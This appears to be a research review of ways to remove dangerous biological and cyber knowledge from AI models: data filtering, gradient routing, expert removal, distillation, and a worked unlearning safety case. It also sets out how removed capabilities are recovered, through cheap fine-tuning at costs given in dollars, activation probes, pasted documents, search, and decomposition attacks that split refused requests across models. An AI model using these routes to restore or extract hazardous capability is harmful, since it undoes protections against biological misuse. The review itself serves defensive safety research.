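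- **Contacts.** The researchers check whether the model's internal activity reveals which distant parts of a folded protein touch. The largest model became 2.8 percentage points less precise on viral proteins and 0.6 points more precise on others.

Filtering generally had a stronger effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as unfiltered ones at ranking viral mutations, but 99 per cent as much at ranking other mutations.

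The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78 per cent of the largest model's decline at predicting hidden letters in viral proteins. The unfiltered models performed best on this family, so filtering could lower performance there the most. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation on mutations fell by only 0.018. The average result for all viruses would therefore badly mislead a developer worried about an influenza pandemic.

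Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered models at predicting hidden letters in viral proteins. The table gives the amount of computation this took. One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. Maiwald and colleagues give the price for the largest model, and the other prices use the same rate.

| Size of model (weights) | Computing power to recover | Approximate cost |
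|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 0.04 exaFLOPs | Less than 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

Recovery made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but not enough to deter an attacker. When the researchers trained the largest recovered model further on laboratory results, it performed almost exactly as well as the unfiltered one.

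Part of the ability came back even without viral data. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins closed 63 per cent of its original gap with the unfiltered model on viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective and selective, but not durable against someone with modest computing power and the relevant data. The attack needed more computing power on larger models, so filtering might be more durable in much larger ones. The researchers trained each model only once and used only one design, so the exact trend with size is uncertain. They also tried only one kind of attack, and another might need less computing power. They did not test whether the models could help someone cause harm.

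### Whether related data can restore the capability

If an attacker needs data on the exact viruses the filter removed, restricting access to that data would protect the model too. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this. When they filtered out only some viral families, the effect was mostly limited to them, so the models had not learned much about one family from the others.

Experiments with Evo 2, a model of DNA, are less encouraging. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) reports that fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight version on related viruses restored its ability to model the excluded kind of virus in 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one chip.

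The two results may be compatible. The viruses in the Evo 2 experiment were related to those missing from the training data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues compared whole virus families, which can have little in common. There was also no version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data for comparison, so we don't know how much of its lost ability the model regained. A developer who relies on restricting data should still check how closely the remaining public sequences resemble the restricted ones.

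The underlying study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), also found that models trained on filtered data may still contain dual-use signals that a simple probe can read from their activations. An attacker who can use a probe may not need to fine-tune the model.

Filtering matters more for these models because few of them have any other protection. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 95 per cent of frontier language models but only 1.4 per cent of other biological models.

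### Why protein models and language models may differ

O'Brien and colleagues call the tamper resistance of filtering state-of-the-art, while Maiwald and colleagues call filtering not durable. They describe similar costs for undoing it, about $50 and at most about $80. Much of the disagreement arises because O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with safeguards that fail even sooner, whereas Maiwald and colleagues asked whether an attacker could afford to undo it.

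Filtering should be more reliable for protein models than for models trained on ordinary text. Protein databases label each entry with the organism it comes from, so a filter can find nearly all the viral entries. Dangerous knowledge in ordinary text has no such label and may be scattered across textbooks, news reports and forum posts.

The same tidy databases also make the attack easier, because most viral sequences are public and ready to use. But an attacker who wants to teach a language model how to grow and handle a virus must collect the right documents and judge which are correct, and some of the knowledge may never have been written down. The $50 cost of reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* excludes the work of finding and checking documents, which could be the larger obstacle for a novice.

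The capability an attacker has to restore also differs between protein models and language models. Maiwald and colleagues restored a model's ability to predict patterns in proteins, while an attacker using a language model may need it to explain a procedure and diagnose mistakes. Recovering a score on WMDP doesn't show that the model can do this. However, a strong language model may pick up these skills quickly from a few good documents because it has already learned the surrounding science.

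It is also unclear whether larger models will be harder to attack. Rathi and Radford found that recovering a removed capability took a smaller share of the original training as language models grew, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that it took a larger share in protein models. Some of the difference may arise because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. A developer shouldn't assume that either trend will hold for frontier models.

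Steph Guerra leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research institute. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she says it is unclear whether anyone will ever build tamper-resistant safeguards. She recommends adding obstacles outside the model as well, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering training data removes useful material along with hazardous material, and the whole model still trains on any hazardous document the filter misses. Filtering also gives the model one fixed set of abilities, so a developer that wants one version for vetted virologists and another for everyone else has to train two models.

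In *gradient routing*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer controls which weights each piece of training data can change. If text about dangerous biology can change only a small, known group of weights, the developer can delete that group after training.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It works as follows:

1. Reserve a few units in each layer for the unwanted subject.
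2. Sort the training data into text that is clearly about the subject, text that clearly isn't, and text that is uncertain.
3. On text about the subject, calculate the gradient as usual, then set it to zero for all the unreserved weights. Only the reserved weights change.
4. On text that clearly isn't about the subject, switch the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
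5. On uncertain text, train the whole model normally.
6. After training, set the reserved weights to zero for good.

Suppose a network had four weights, with the last one reserved for biology, and a sentence about bacteria produced the gradient (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.5). SGTM would set the gradient to (0, 0, 0, 0.5) before updating the weights, so the sentence would affect only the last weight.

The uncertain text in step 5 may contain hazardous material, but most of what the model learns from that material ends up in the reserved weights. This happens because, once those weights specialise in a subject, they also respond most strongly to unlabelled text about it. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption. They tested it by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-weight model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) left unlabelled.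 After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 tokens of it, which is 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount.

In a more realistic test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and used SGTM to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter but less than the weak one. It also slowed general learning, as if the model had trained with 5 or 6 per cent less computing power.

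The advantage largely disappeared after the models were retrained on biology. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million biology tokens after either SGTM or strict filtering, 85 million after weak filtering, and 13 million after RMU. SGTM therefore resists retraining about as well as strict filtering does, and the model loses less knowledge of other subjects.

### Modules that the developer can switch off

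*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The company AE Studio developed its method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small group of units, or module, to every layer for each dual-use subject. When the model trains on virology text, the main network and the virology module work together, and the module always learns from the text. In their main experiment, the main network learned from it only half the time. Letting the main network learn more often makes the model better at virology but leaves more of the subject behind when the developer deletes the module.

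Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the rare programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each of the four modules can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. With a module off, the model did about as badly in that subject as a model trained on filtered data, and it kept nearly all its general ability. They found the same pattern in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap in performance between having a module on and having it off grew with model size.

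They express results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through training. When they left half the training data unlabelled, the average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. GRAM did clearly better, but an ordinary model has usually learned a good deal by 60 per cent of the way through training, so the GRAM model was still far from ignorant of those subjects.

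There is little evidence that GRAM withstands retraining. It did about as well as filtering and much better than an unlearning method, but Roland and colleagues retrained the models on only about 500,000 tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used up to 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues say that their test represents a limited attacker and that partial recovery is likely with more data.

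A simpler method did about as well on most measures. The developer trains the main model on filtered data, freezes it, and trains a small add-on for each subject. But the add-ons interfered with one another when several were on at once, and the method was as vulnerable to missing labels as ordinary filtering.

The kind of safety case GRAM can support depends on where the module is kept. If the developer deletes the virology module and publishes the remaining weights, it can try to argue inability, though retraining could restore the capability. If the developer hosts the model and keeps the module for approved customers, the capability still exists on its servers, so the argument has to rely on safeguards. That argument fails if someone steals the module or a software error turns it on for the wrong users, much as a misplaced flag turned off Anthropic's biological filters.

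Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any production models and isn't sure it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. SGTM is also still a research method. Filtering is already in use. The developers of Evo 2 and of the protein model ESM3-open left viral data out of their training sets, and Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies do at least basic filtering.

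### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM require training a new model from scratch, so they can't be used on existing models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. In these models, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

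The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text.
2. Copy them to create new experts, and weaken the originals.
3. Continue training. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and ordinary text changes only the original ones. The router learns to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep other tokens away from them.
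4. Delete the new experts.
5. Apply a light round of RMU to suppress hazardous knowledge that stayed behind.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open-weight models. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion weights, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on WMDP biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points.

They then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary data, the kind developers use to make a model more helpful. Its biology score rose from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent. The score of a model unlearned with RMU alone rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, close to the original model's 83.2.

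This difference is impressive, but it is probably weak evidence about attackers. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer reattaches the new experts before this fine-tuning and deletes them afterwards, so hazardous knowledge can go into them instead of the rest of the model. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so anything the model learns goes into the remaining weights. An attacker would also train on hazardous text rather than ordinary instructions.

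REX is also closer to unlearning than SGTM and GRAM are. The original experts once held the hazardous knowledge, and some of it remains in them and in shared parts of the network, so a final round of RMU is needed. Because a developer can't claim that the public version never learned the subject, that version would need the held-out-facts test as much as any other unlearned model.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

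A developer can also distill an unlearned model to try to remove knowledge that unlearning only suppressed. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. The student starts with random weights and learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it cannot learn facts about viruses that remain in the teacher's weights but never affect those outputs.

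Rathi and Radford cite a 2025 result by Lee and colleagues, who pre-trained a model from scratch in this way and matched the performance of a model trained only on harmless data. The method does not need a perfect filter because, after unlearning, the teacher model no longer produces the hazardous answers.

However, distillation is expensive because the student needs its own pre-training. A developer who wants a student as large as the teacher must pay for nearly a second full training run, and for running the teacher on all the data. This loses most of the saving that made unlearning attractive. The extra cost would be lower for companies that already distil large models into smaller ones to sell.

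The unlearning also has to keep hints out of the teacher's outputs. If gradient difference makes the teacher avoid a right answer too strongly, the student will learn to avoid it too, and that avoidance will still reveal the answer.

### The methods compared

The table compares the evidence for each method that removes or isolates a subject.

| Study and method | What the developer removes | Cost to the developer | Tamper resistance shown | Largest model tested |
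|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, document filtering | Documents with dangerous biology terms | Under 1% of training compute, and up to 9% of documents | Up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | 6.9 billion weights |
| Chen and colleagues, document filtering | Documents that a classifier scores as harmful | A small classifier run over all the data | Not tested | "Medium" |
| Rathi and Radford, token removal | Medical tokens | A small classifier, and a slight loss in biology | 13 times as many tokens as RMU | 1.8 billion |
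| Maiwald and colleagues, protein filtering | Viral proteins and their close relatives | Up to 4.8% of the database | Full recovery for under $80 | 3 billion |
| Shilov and colleagues, SGTM | Reserved units in each layer | 5 to 6% of training compute | 92 million tokens, as for a strict filter | 254 million |
| Roland and colleagues, GRAM | One module per subject | No extra training compute, but a larger network | Similar to filtering against 500,000 tokens | 5 billion |
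| Jin and colleagues, REX | Added experts | Further training of a finished model | 42.8% on WMDP biology after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning | About 35 billion |

The figures for tamper resistance aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used models of different sizes and different targets for recovery. Training usually takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so undoing SGTM in the Wikipedia model would take about 0.3 exaFLOPs, including the ordinary text that Shilov and colleagues mixed in. At Maiwald and colleagues' prices, that would cost about one dollar. A developer who cites "92 million tokens" in a safety case should also give the price and say how hard the data would be to find.

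All these methods also depend on sorting the training data by subject. A developer can do this for virology, at least roughly, but it is much harder for cybersecurity, which relies heavily on general skills such as persistence. A model can learn those skills from almost any kind of text, so there is no set of documents to filter out and no single module to delete.

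## When removed knowledge returns through search, documents or reasoning

A developer could remove all knowledge of a subject from a model's weights and still offer a product that helps people with that subject. The model may be able to search the web, read uploaded files and run programs, and its user can ask another model for the missing information.

Tests of removal measure whether a fact is missing from the model's weights. A safety case needs a claim about a task, for instance that a novice with access to the whole system could not make a dangerous virus. Removing the fact from the weights doesn't establish that claim, because the system can still recover it through search, documents or reasoning.

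### How missing knowledge comes back

The simplest way to return removed knowledge to a model is to give it the text. A user can paste a paper into the prompt, or the model can write a search query and the surrounding software can add the results to the model's input. The model then processes the passage as it would any other.

A model can also infer what it lacks from the general science it kept.

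Finally, an attacker can use a decomposition attack, described in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025), to break a request that any safety system would refuse into a series of ordinary questions. The attacker could send the difficult but innocent questions to the strongest hosted model and the rest to a weaker open-weight model that refuses nothing. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, gives such splitting as one reason why developers find it hard to define unacceptable behaviour.

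The developer of a hosted model can screen uploads and the results of its own search tool but can't see what a user asks elsewhere. With open weights, users can connect the model to any search tool.

### An open-book exam for filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when a filtered model gets the missing material in its prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from them. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could answer from memory and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models answered the questions with and without the abstracts.

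Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when given the abstracts. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights, but the filtered models could still get them from the abstracts.

Models with circuit breaking resisted this attack. Like RMU, circuit breaking retrains a finished model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual activations. This also affects hazardous text in the prompt, so the models tended to fail even when the prompt contained the answer. But after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on hazardous text and then supplied the abstracts, none of them resisted, including those with both protections.

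The exam mostly tests reading comprehension. The questions were designed to be easy for anyone with the right abstract, and the researchers supplied that abstract each time. A real attacker's model would have to find the paper, notice where it conflicts with others, and combine several of them. The result is good evidence that filtering doesn't stop a model from using a document it is given, but it doesn't show how much the document would help a novice.

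O'Brien and colleagues argue that if hazardous information is easy to find, a model probably adds little, because people can search for it themselves. This is reasonable for a chatbot that repeats what it has read, but less convincing for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps. An agent can run hundreds of searches and turn the results into a plan, which a novice may be unable to do alone. OpenAI judges how much a model helps novices create a known biological threat by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021, so this kind of help could count.

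### The recombination argument

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that unlearning cannot fully control what a model is able to do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To unlearn something, the developer has to supply examples of it.
2. A fact is fairly localised in a model, but a capability comes from many facts and skills working together, often across several subjects.
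3. Many of these parts are harmless and useful on their own, so the developer keeps them.
4. A model that keeps the parts may put them together again.

One of their examples is a model that has unlearned certain chemical syntheses but rebuilds the ability from the ordinary chemistry it kept. It might even find a different synthesis that is harder to detect. They conclude that unlearning is suited to removing particular data, and that researchers should develop other approaches for controlling capabilities.

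The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, gave a similar warning about filtering in its June 2025 report on mitigations. A model might combine general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques and help with a harmful synthesis, even though neither subject is a problem by itself.

The argument is persuasive about what removal can guarantee, but much less informative about how often a model will succeed in recombining the knowledge it kept. Barez and colleagues ran no experiments, and O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that such recombination doesn't happen automatically. Their filtered models kept nearly all their general knowledge, yet scored at chance on hazardous biology when they had to rate each possible answer separately instead of choosing from a list.

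But those models were weak and answered immediately. A model that can reason at length has a much better chance of working out the knowledge it is missing. So a developer can't assume that removal that worked in one generation of models will work in the next, even with the same filter. To test for recombination, the developer should give the unlearned model plenty of time, the tools its users will have, and tasks it could complete by more than one route.

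### When a missing fact stops a novice

Suppose a novice's plan depends on one setting that unlearning has removed from the model, and the setting has ten plausible values. Trying them all would take at most ten afternoons if each trial takes an afternoon, but the missing setting could end the project if each trial takes a month and uses up material that is hard to get.

Removal is therefore most useful for a fact that is hard to find, impossible to deduce and slow to discover by trial and error. The attacker must also be unable to do without it. If another method achieves the same result, the model may suggest that instead.

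A novice's ignorance can also make unlearning more protective. An unlearned model may confidently give a wrong answer, and a novice may not realise that anything is missing, while an expert would notice and look it up. Search weakens this protection because an agent with general scientific knowledge can check its answer against published papers.

Where these conditions don't hold, removal mainly delays the attacker. The delay can still help, since some attackers will give up and others will attract attention, but it doesn't support a claim that the system can't do the task.

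| What the developer removes | Example | Likely effect if the system can search and reason |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary fact that few sources contain | An unpublished laboratory measurement | May stop a novice, as long as the sources stay restricted |
| A published specialist technique | A protocol in a scientific journal | Costs time, unless the developer also controls search and uploads |
| A conclusion that follows from general science | A predictable chemical reaction | Little effect on a model that reasons well |
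| A skill built from general abilities | Finding flaws in software | Little effect, unless the model also becomes worse at ordinary work |

### Biology and cybersecurity

Some biological knowledge fits the first two rows. Most people who use a model never need the details of how to grow a particular virus, and a wrong guess about them can waste weeks of laboratory work. But removal only covers this specialised knowledge. An attacker can also use the model's general skill at designing experiments and explaining why they fail, which biologists want it to keep.

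In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders rely on much the same skill. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to find it and understand how someone could exploit it, which is most of an attacker's work. An attacker can also get much of the missing information from the target, by putting a public program's source code in the prompt and letting the model run the program, which can test a guess within seconds. Barez and colleagues give security exploits as an example of something a model could rebuild from basic programming concepts.

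Removing security knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them. If the model writes software for a company, the vulnerabilities it misses can end up in that company's products.

The Singapore Consensus reflects this difference in its research priorities. For biological and chemical security, Bengio and colleagues list shared filters for training data, unlearning that resists tampering, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. For cybersecurity, they list harder tests of offensive ability, tools that favour defenders, faster repair of vulnerabilities and monitoring of groups of agents, but neither filters nor unlearning. They do say elsewhere that the choice of training data can limit knowledge of cyberattacks, though they acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand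 which types of capability this approach works for.

### The cost to legitimate users

The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all dual-use material from the training data would severely reduce a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Circuit breaking may also make a model less useful. If it stops the model from using an abstract pasted in by an attacker, it will probably also stop the model from summarising one for a vaccine researcher.

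WMDP and MMLU don't measure this drawback well, because their harmful and harmless questions cover different topics. In August 2026, Kale and Harris released ConceptGuard, a benchmark that tests harmful and benign uses of the same concept. They started with a public collection of harmful requests and GPT-3.5's harmful answers, and identified the general concept behind each one, such as encryption or social engineering. For each harmful answer, GPT-5 then wrote a benign question and answer about the same concept. The benchmark has 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts, with cybersecurity the most common at 302 pairs.

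Kale and Harris fine-tuned four models on both halves, then used four unlearning methods to remove the harmful half. GPT-5.4 graded the models' answers to harmful questions for harm and their answers to benign questions for helpfulness. Contextual separation, the main measure, is the difference:

$$\text{separation} = \text{helpfulness} - \text{harm}$$

A model scores near zero if it answers everything or nothing. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its original version. UNDIAL trains the model on its own output probabilities after lowering those of the unwanted words.

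| Version of the model | Harm | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient difference | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the benign half and on refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on the benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

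Gradient difference reduced harm the most of the four methods, but the model lost nearly two thirds of its helpfulness. RMU preserved most of the helpfulness but left the model four times as harmful as the one that never saw the harmful half. RMU's separation improved with model size, from 0.26 on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 0.53 on one with 32 billion.

The damage is hard for a developer to predict because the results for individual concepts vary between models. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. A vaccine company or a security firm would have to test the model it planned to use on its own kind of work.

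ConceptGuard excludes inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so its results apply more to fraud and disinformation than to catastrophic harm. The models had also learned the harmful answers just before unlearning. Kale and Harris used the same untuned settings throughout, and better settings might narrow the gap.

A high score on ConceptGuard would not prove that a model had lost a capability. If a model can still explain encryption to a student, it still has knowledge of encryption, and an attacker can claim to be a student. A model scores well on ConceptGuard by judging the request, which refusal training teaches, and this may be why the version trained on refusals beat all four unlearning methods. Kale and Harris warn that this version's score doesn't show whether any capability is gone. A developer who wants to allow good uses of a body of knowledge and block bad ones has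 to leave that knowledge in the model, and so can't claim inability.

### Versions for verified users

If a question is harmless from one person and dangerous from another, the developer needs to know who is asking. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A model can't tell from the conversation who is asking, because the user can invent a background.

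Wybitul proposes that developers divide sensitive knowledge into categories and refuse questions in each category until the user has passed a suitable check. For moderate risks, this could be an identity check, at a one-off cost of less than $2 per user. For high risks, the user might need an existing certificate for handling dangerous pathogens. There are three ways to enforce the categories:

- The developer trains separate models and gives each user the one they are entitled to. Attackers can't extract knowledge that the model never had, but Wybitul considers this impractical because the developer might need dozens of versions.
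- The developer puts each category in its own module, and the system checks the user's authorisation when the module becomes active. An attacker who keeps the module inactive to avoid the check also loses the knowledge in it.
- The developer uses classifiers to recognise the category of an answer. This is the easiest to build, but the classifier is often a weaker model than the one it monitors, and attackers can exploit the difference.

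Wybitul's proposal is untested. GRAM has since made separate versions look more practical, though only in small research models.

The overall burden on users may be modest. Using Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude, Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would affect 0.85 per cent of queries. For comparison, he cites about 0.5 per cent for queries that one existing set of classifiers refuses by mistake. But the burden would fall unevenly, and a virologist might need verification for most of a working day's queries. Checks also link people's names to sensitive questions, and a researcher in a country without the right certificate could lose access altogether.

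O'Brien and colleagues suggest another arrangement that uses the open-book result. The developer could filter dangerous biology out of a hosted model and keep it in a database that the model can search only for trusted users. That would avoid training a second model. An untrusted user who already has the documents could still paste them in, so the developer would also need to screen prompts.

### Whether removal is worthwhile for hosted models

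Leading hosted models already have classifiers that screen questions and answers, and there is a real dispute about what removal adds to them.

One argument against removal is that it doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text it finds on the web. A developer that lets its model browse needs classifiers, or training that makes the model decline, and if these work, they also cover whatever is in the weights. Narrow removal may achieve little, while broad removal would make the model much less useful to scientists. Chen and colleagues' narrow filter, for example, cut a model's margin over guessing by only a third. Classifiers also let the developer respond to a newly discovered attack without retraining the main model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers rely more heavily on measures applied after deployment because they can implement and assess them more reliably.

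The case for removing knowledge is that classifiers fail. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) reports that both people and automated attacks can consistently get around the safeguards on frontier systems, though developers have greatly increased the effort this takes. Classifiers can also be switched off by mistake, as Anthropic's were for its contractors. In both situations, a model can reveal less if the dangerous knowledge has been removed. Very few users need detailed virology, so a developer could remove it from the general version of a model and lose little.

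The dispute depends on how often the model can recover the removed knowledge, as an example with invented numbers shows. If 10 of every 1,000 dangerous requests get past the classifiers, and removal makes nine of those ten answers useless, only one request gets real help, a reduction of 90 per cent. If the model can also search, and finds the missing material 80 per cent of the time, about seven of the nine useless answers become useful again. Roughly eight requests then get real help, and removal has reduced the risk by only 18 per cent.

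The value of removal therefore depends on how often the system can recover the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' exam can't be used to estimate that rate, because the models always received the right abstract. The developer can lower the rate by screening search results, but this may not help much if the screening uses the same classifiers that the attacker has already beaten.

Part of the disagreement is about what to remove. Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers share filters for content such as bioweapon protocols, which no developer benefits from having in its training data. The Frontier Model Forum worries mainly about losing general science. Both can be right, because a developer of a hosted model could filter out explicit protocols with little effect on its users, keep the rest of biology, and rely on classifiers to catch dangerous uses of what remains.

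## A worked safety case that relies on unlearning

Suppose a developer has a general-purpose language model named Larch. Larch and all the figures about it are invented. Before unlearning, Larch could give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon. The developer has retrained the finished model to remove the knowledge behind that help and now wants to release it.

### The top claim and its scope

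The developer's top claim is that, over the next year, Larch will add at most 0.02 successful biological attacks to the number expected without it. At that rate, there would be an average of one extra attack every 50 years. A government would probably demand a much lower threshold, but this one keeps the arithmetic simple.

The claim holds only within this scope:

- The attackers are novices. The developer takes its definition from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*: people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Trained virologists and governments would need a separate case.
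- Users can send prompts, upload files and let Larch search the web.
- The case covers one version of the weights, compressed to 4 bits.
- The case lasts 12 months, and ends sooner if the developer updates the model, adds a tool or changes who can use it.

### Five supporting claims

The developer divides the top claim into five:

- Claim 1: the developer removed the right knowledge. Without it a novice will fail, even with all the general science and reasoning that Larch has kept. The evidence is a study of the steps in an attack and the opinion of outside biologists.
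- Claim 2: the knowledge is gone under strong elicitation. Skilled testers with good prompts, tools and plenty of time can't get it from the model. The evidence is a private exam and six weeks of red-teaming.
- Claim 3: the knowledge stays gone under any further training that a novice could afford. The evidence is a set of retraining attacks, with the cost of each.
- Claim 4: nobody can cheaply supply the knowledge from outside, for example by uploading papers or letting Larch search for them. The evidence is a test in which Larch attempts long tasks with the web available.
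- Claim 5: the model that the developer tested is the model that people use. The evidence is a record of every copy of the weights and every route by which anyone can reach them.

If all five hold, a novice should get little more from Larch than from a search engine. The table compares each claim with the published evidence on unlearning.

| Claim | State of the evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Right knowledge | Untested | The main tests measure exam answers, not whether a novice would fail without them |
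| 2. Gone under elicitation | Partly supported | Several methods bring exam scores close to guessing, but hand-written jailbreaks have recovered knowledge from unlearned models |
| 3. Stays gone | Contradicted for most methods | Retraining usually restores the knowledge at little cost |
| 4. Not supplied from outside | Contradicted for short questions, untested for long tasks | Models that never learned a subject answer well when they are given the right document |
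| 5. Same model | Depends on the developer | A company can check this for a hosted model, though compression and forgotten access routes have caused trouble |

Claim 3 is the weakest. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the results reported by inventors of defences with those of other researchers who attack the same defences. The inventors often report that a model withstands thousands of training examples or more. As far as Casper and colleagues know, the best result under outside attack is several hundred training steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and the novice in Larch's safety case has up to $30,000.

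The developer might do better to train a new model on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining, though that result is now disputed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that those models resist retraining much less than they seemed to, and proves that a lack of information in the released weights can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. To establish Claim 3, even a developer that removed the information perfectly would also have to show that the model learns the subject slowly.

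The gap under Claim 4 would be easier to fill. Human experts search the web better than novices, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also search for it badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Larch's developer still has a copy of the model from before the unlearning, so it could give both versions the same search tool and the same harmless but demanding tasks, then compare how far each gets.

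For Claim 5, the developer could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested and regularly compare it with that of the weights in use. The developer has to test the compressed weights, because Sadhu and colleagues found that 4-bit compression can partly reverse unlearning.

### The calculation

Even a careful developer will be unsure whether its five claims are true, so it has to put a figure on the risk that remains. The developer of Larch starts with three estimates:

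- Novices make 50 serious attempts a year.
- Without Larch, each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success.
- With Larch's original knowledge, each attempt would have a 0.5 per cent chance.

The full capability would therefore add this many successes a year:

$$50 \times (0.005 - 0.001) = 0.2$$

Let $q$ be the chance that an attacker undoes the removal, whether by a jailbreak, retraining or an uploaded paper. The expected number of added successes a year is then $0.2 \times q$. The developer estimates from its tests that $q$ is 5 per cent, which gives 0.01, half the threshold. If $q$ were 90 per cent, the result would be 0.18, nine times the threshold.

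The reviewers find that the red team retrained Larch at only one learning rate. They think the developer is probably right, but they give 20 per cent credence to the possibility that the tests missed a serious weakness and that $q$ is really 90 per cent. Their estimate is:

$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.18 = 0.044$$

The case fails by a wide margin, although the reviewers think the developer's figure is four times as likely to be right as the alternative. More than four fifths of the estimated risk comes from the chance that the tests were wrong.

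This step follows a formula from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. If $X$ is a catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument for safety is sound, then:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A report usually gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of an outcome X if the report's reasoning A is right. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

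They also point out that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. Larch's case can tolerate a doubt of only about 6 per cent, the level at which the estimate is 0.02. Suppose another team attacks Larch by different means and finds nothing. For that result to lower the reviewers' doubt from 20 per cent to 6, the new attack must have had at least a 75 per cent chance of exposing the weakness if it was there. Repeating the first team's attack would reduce the doubt very little.

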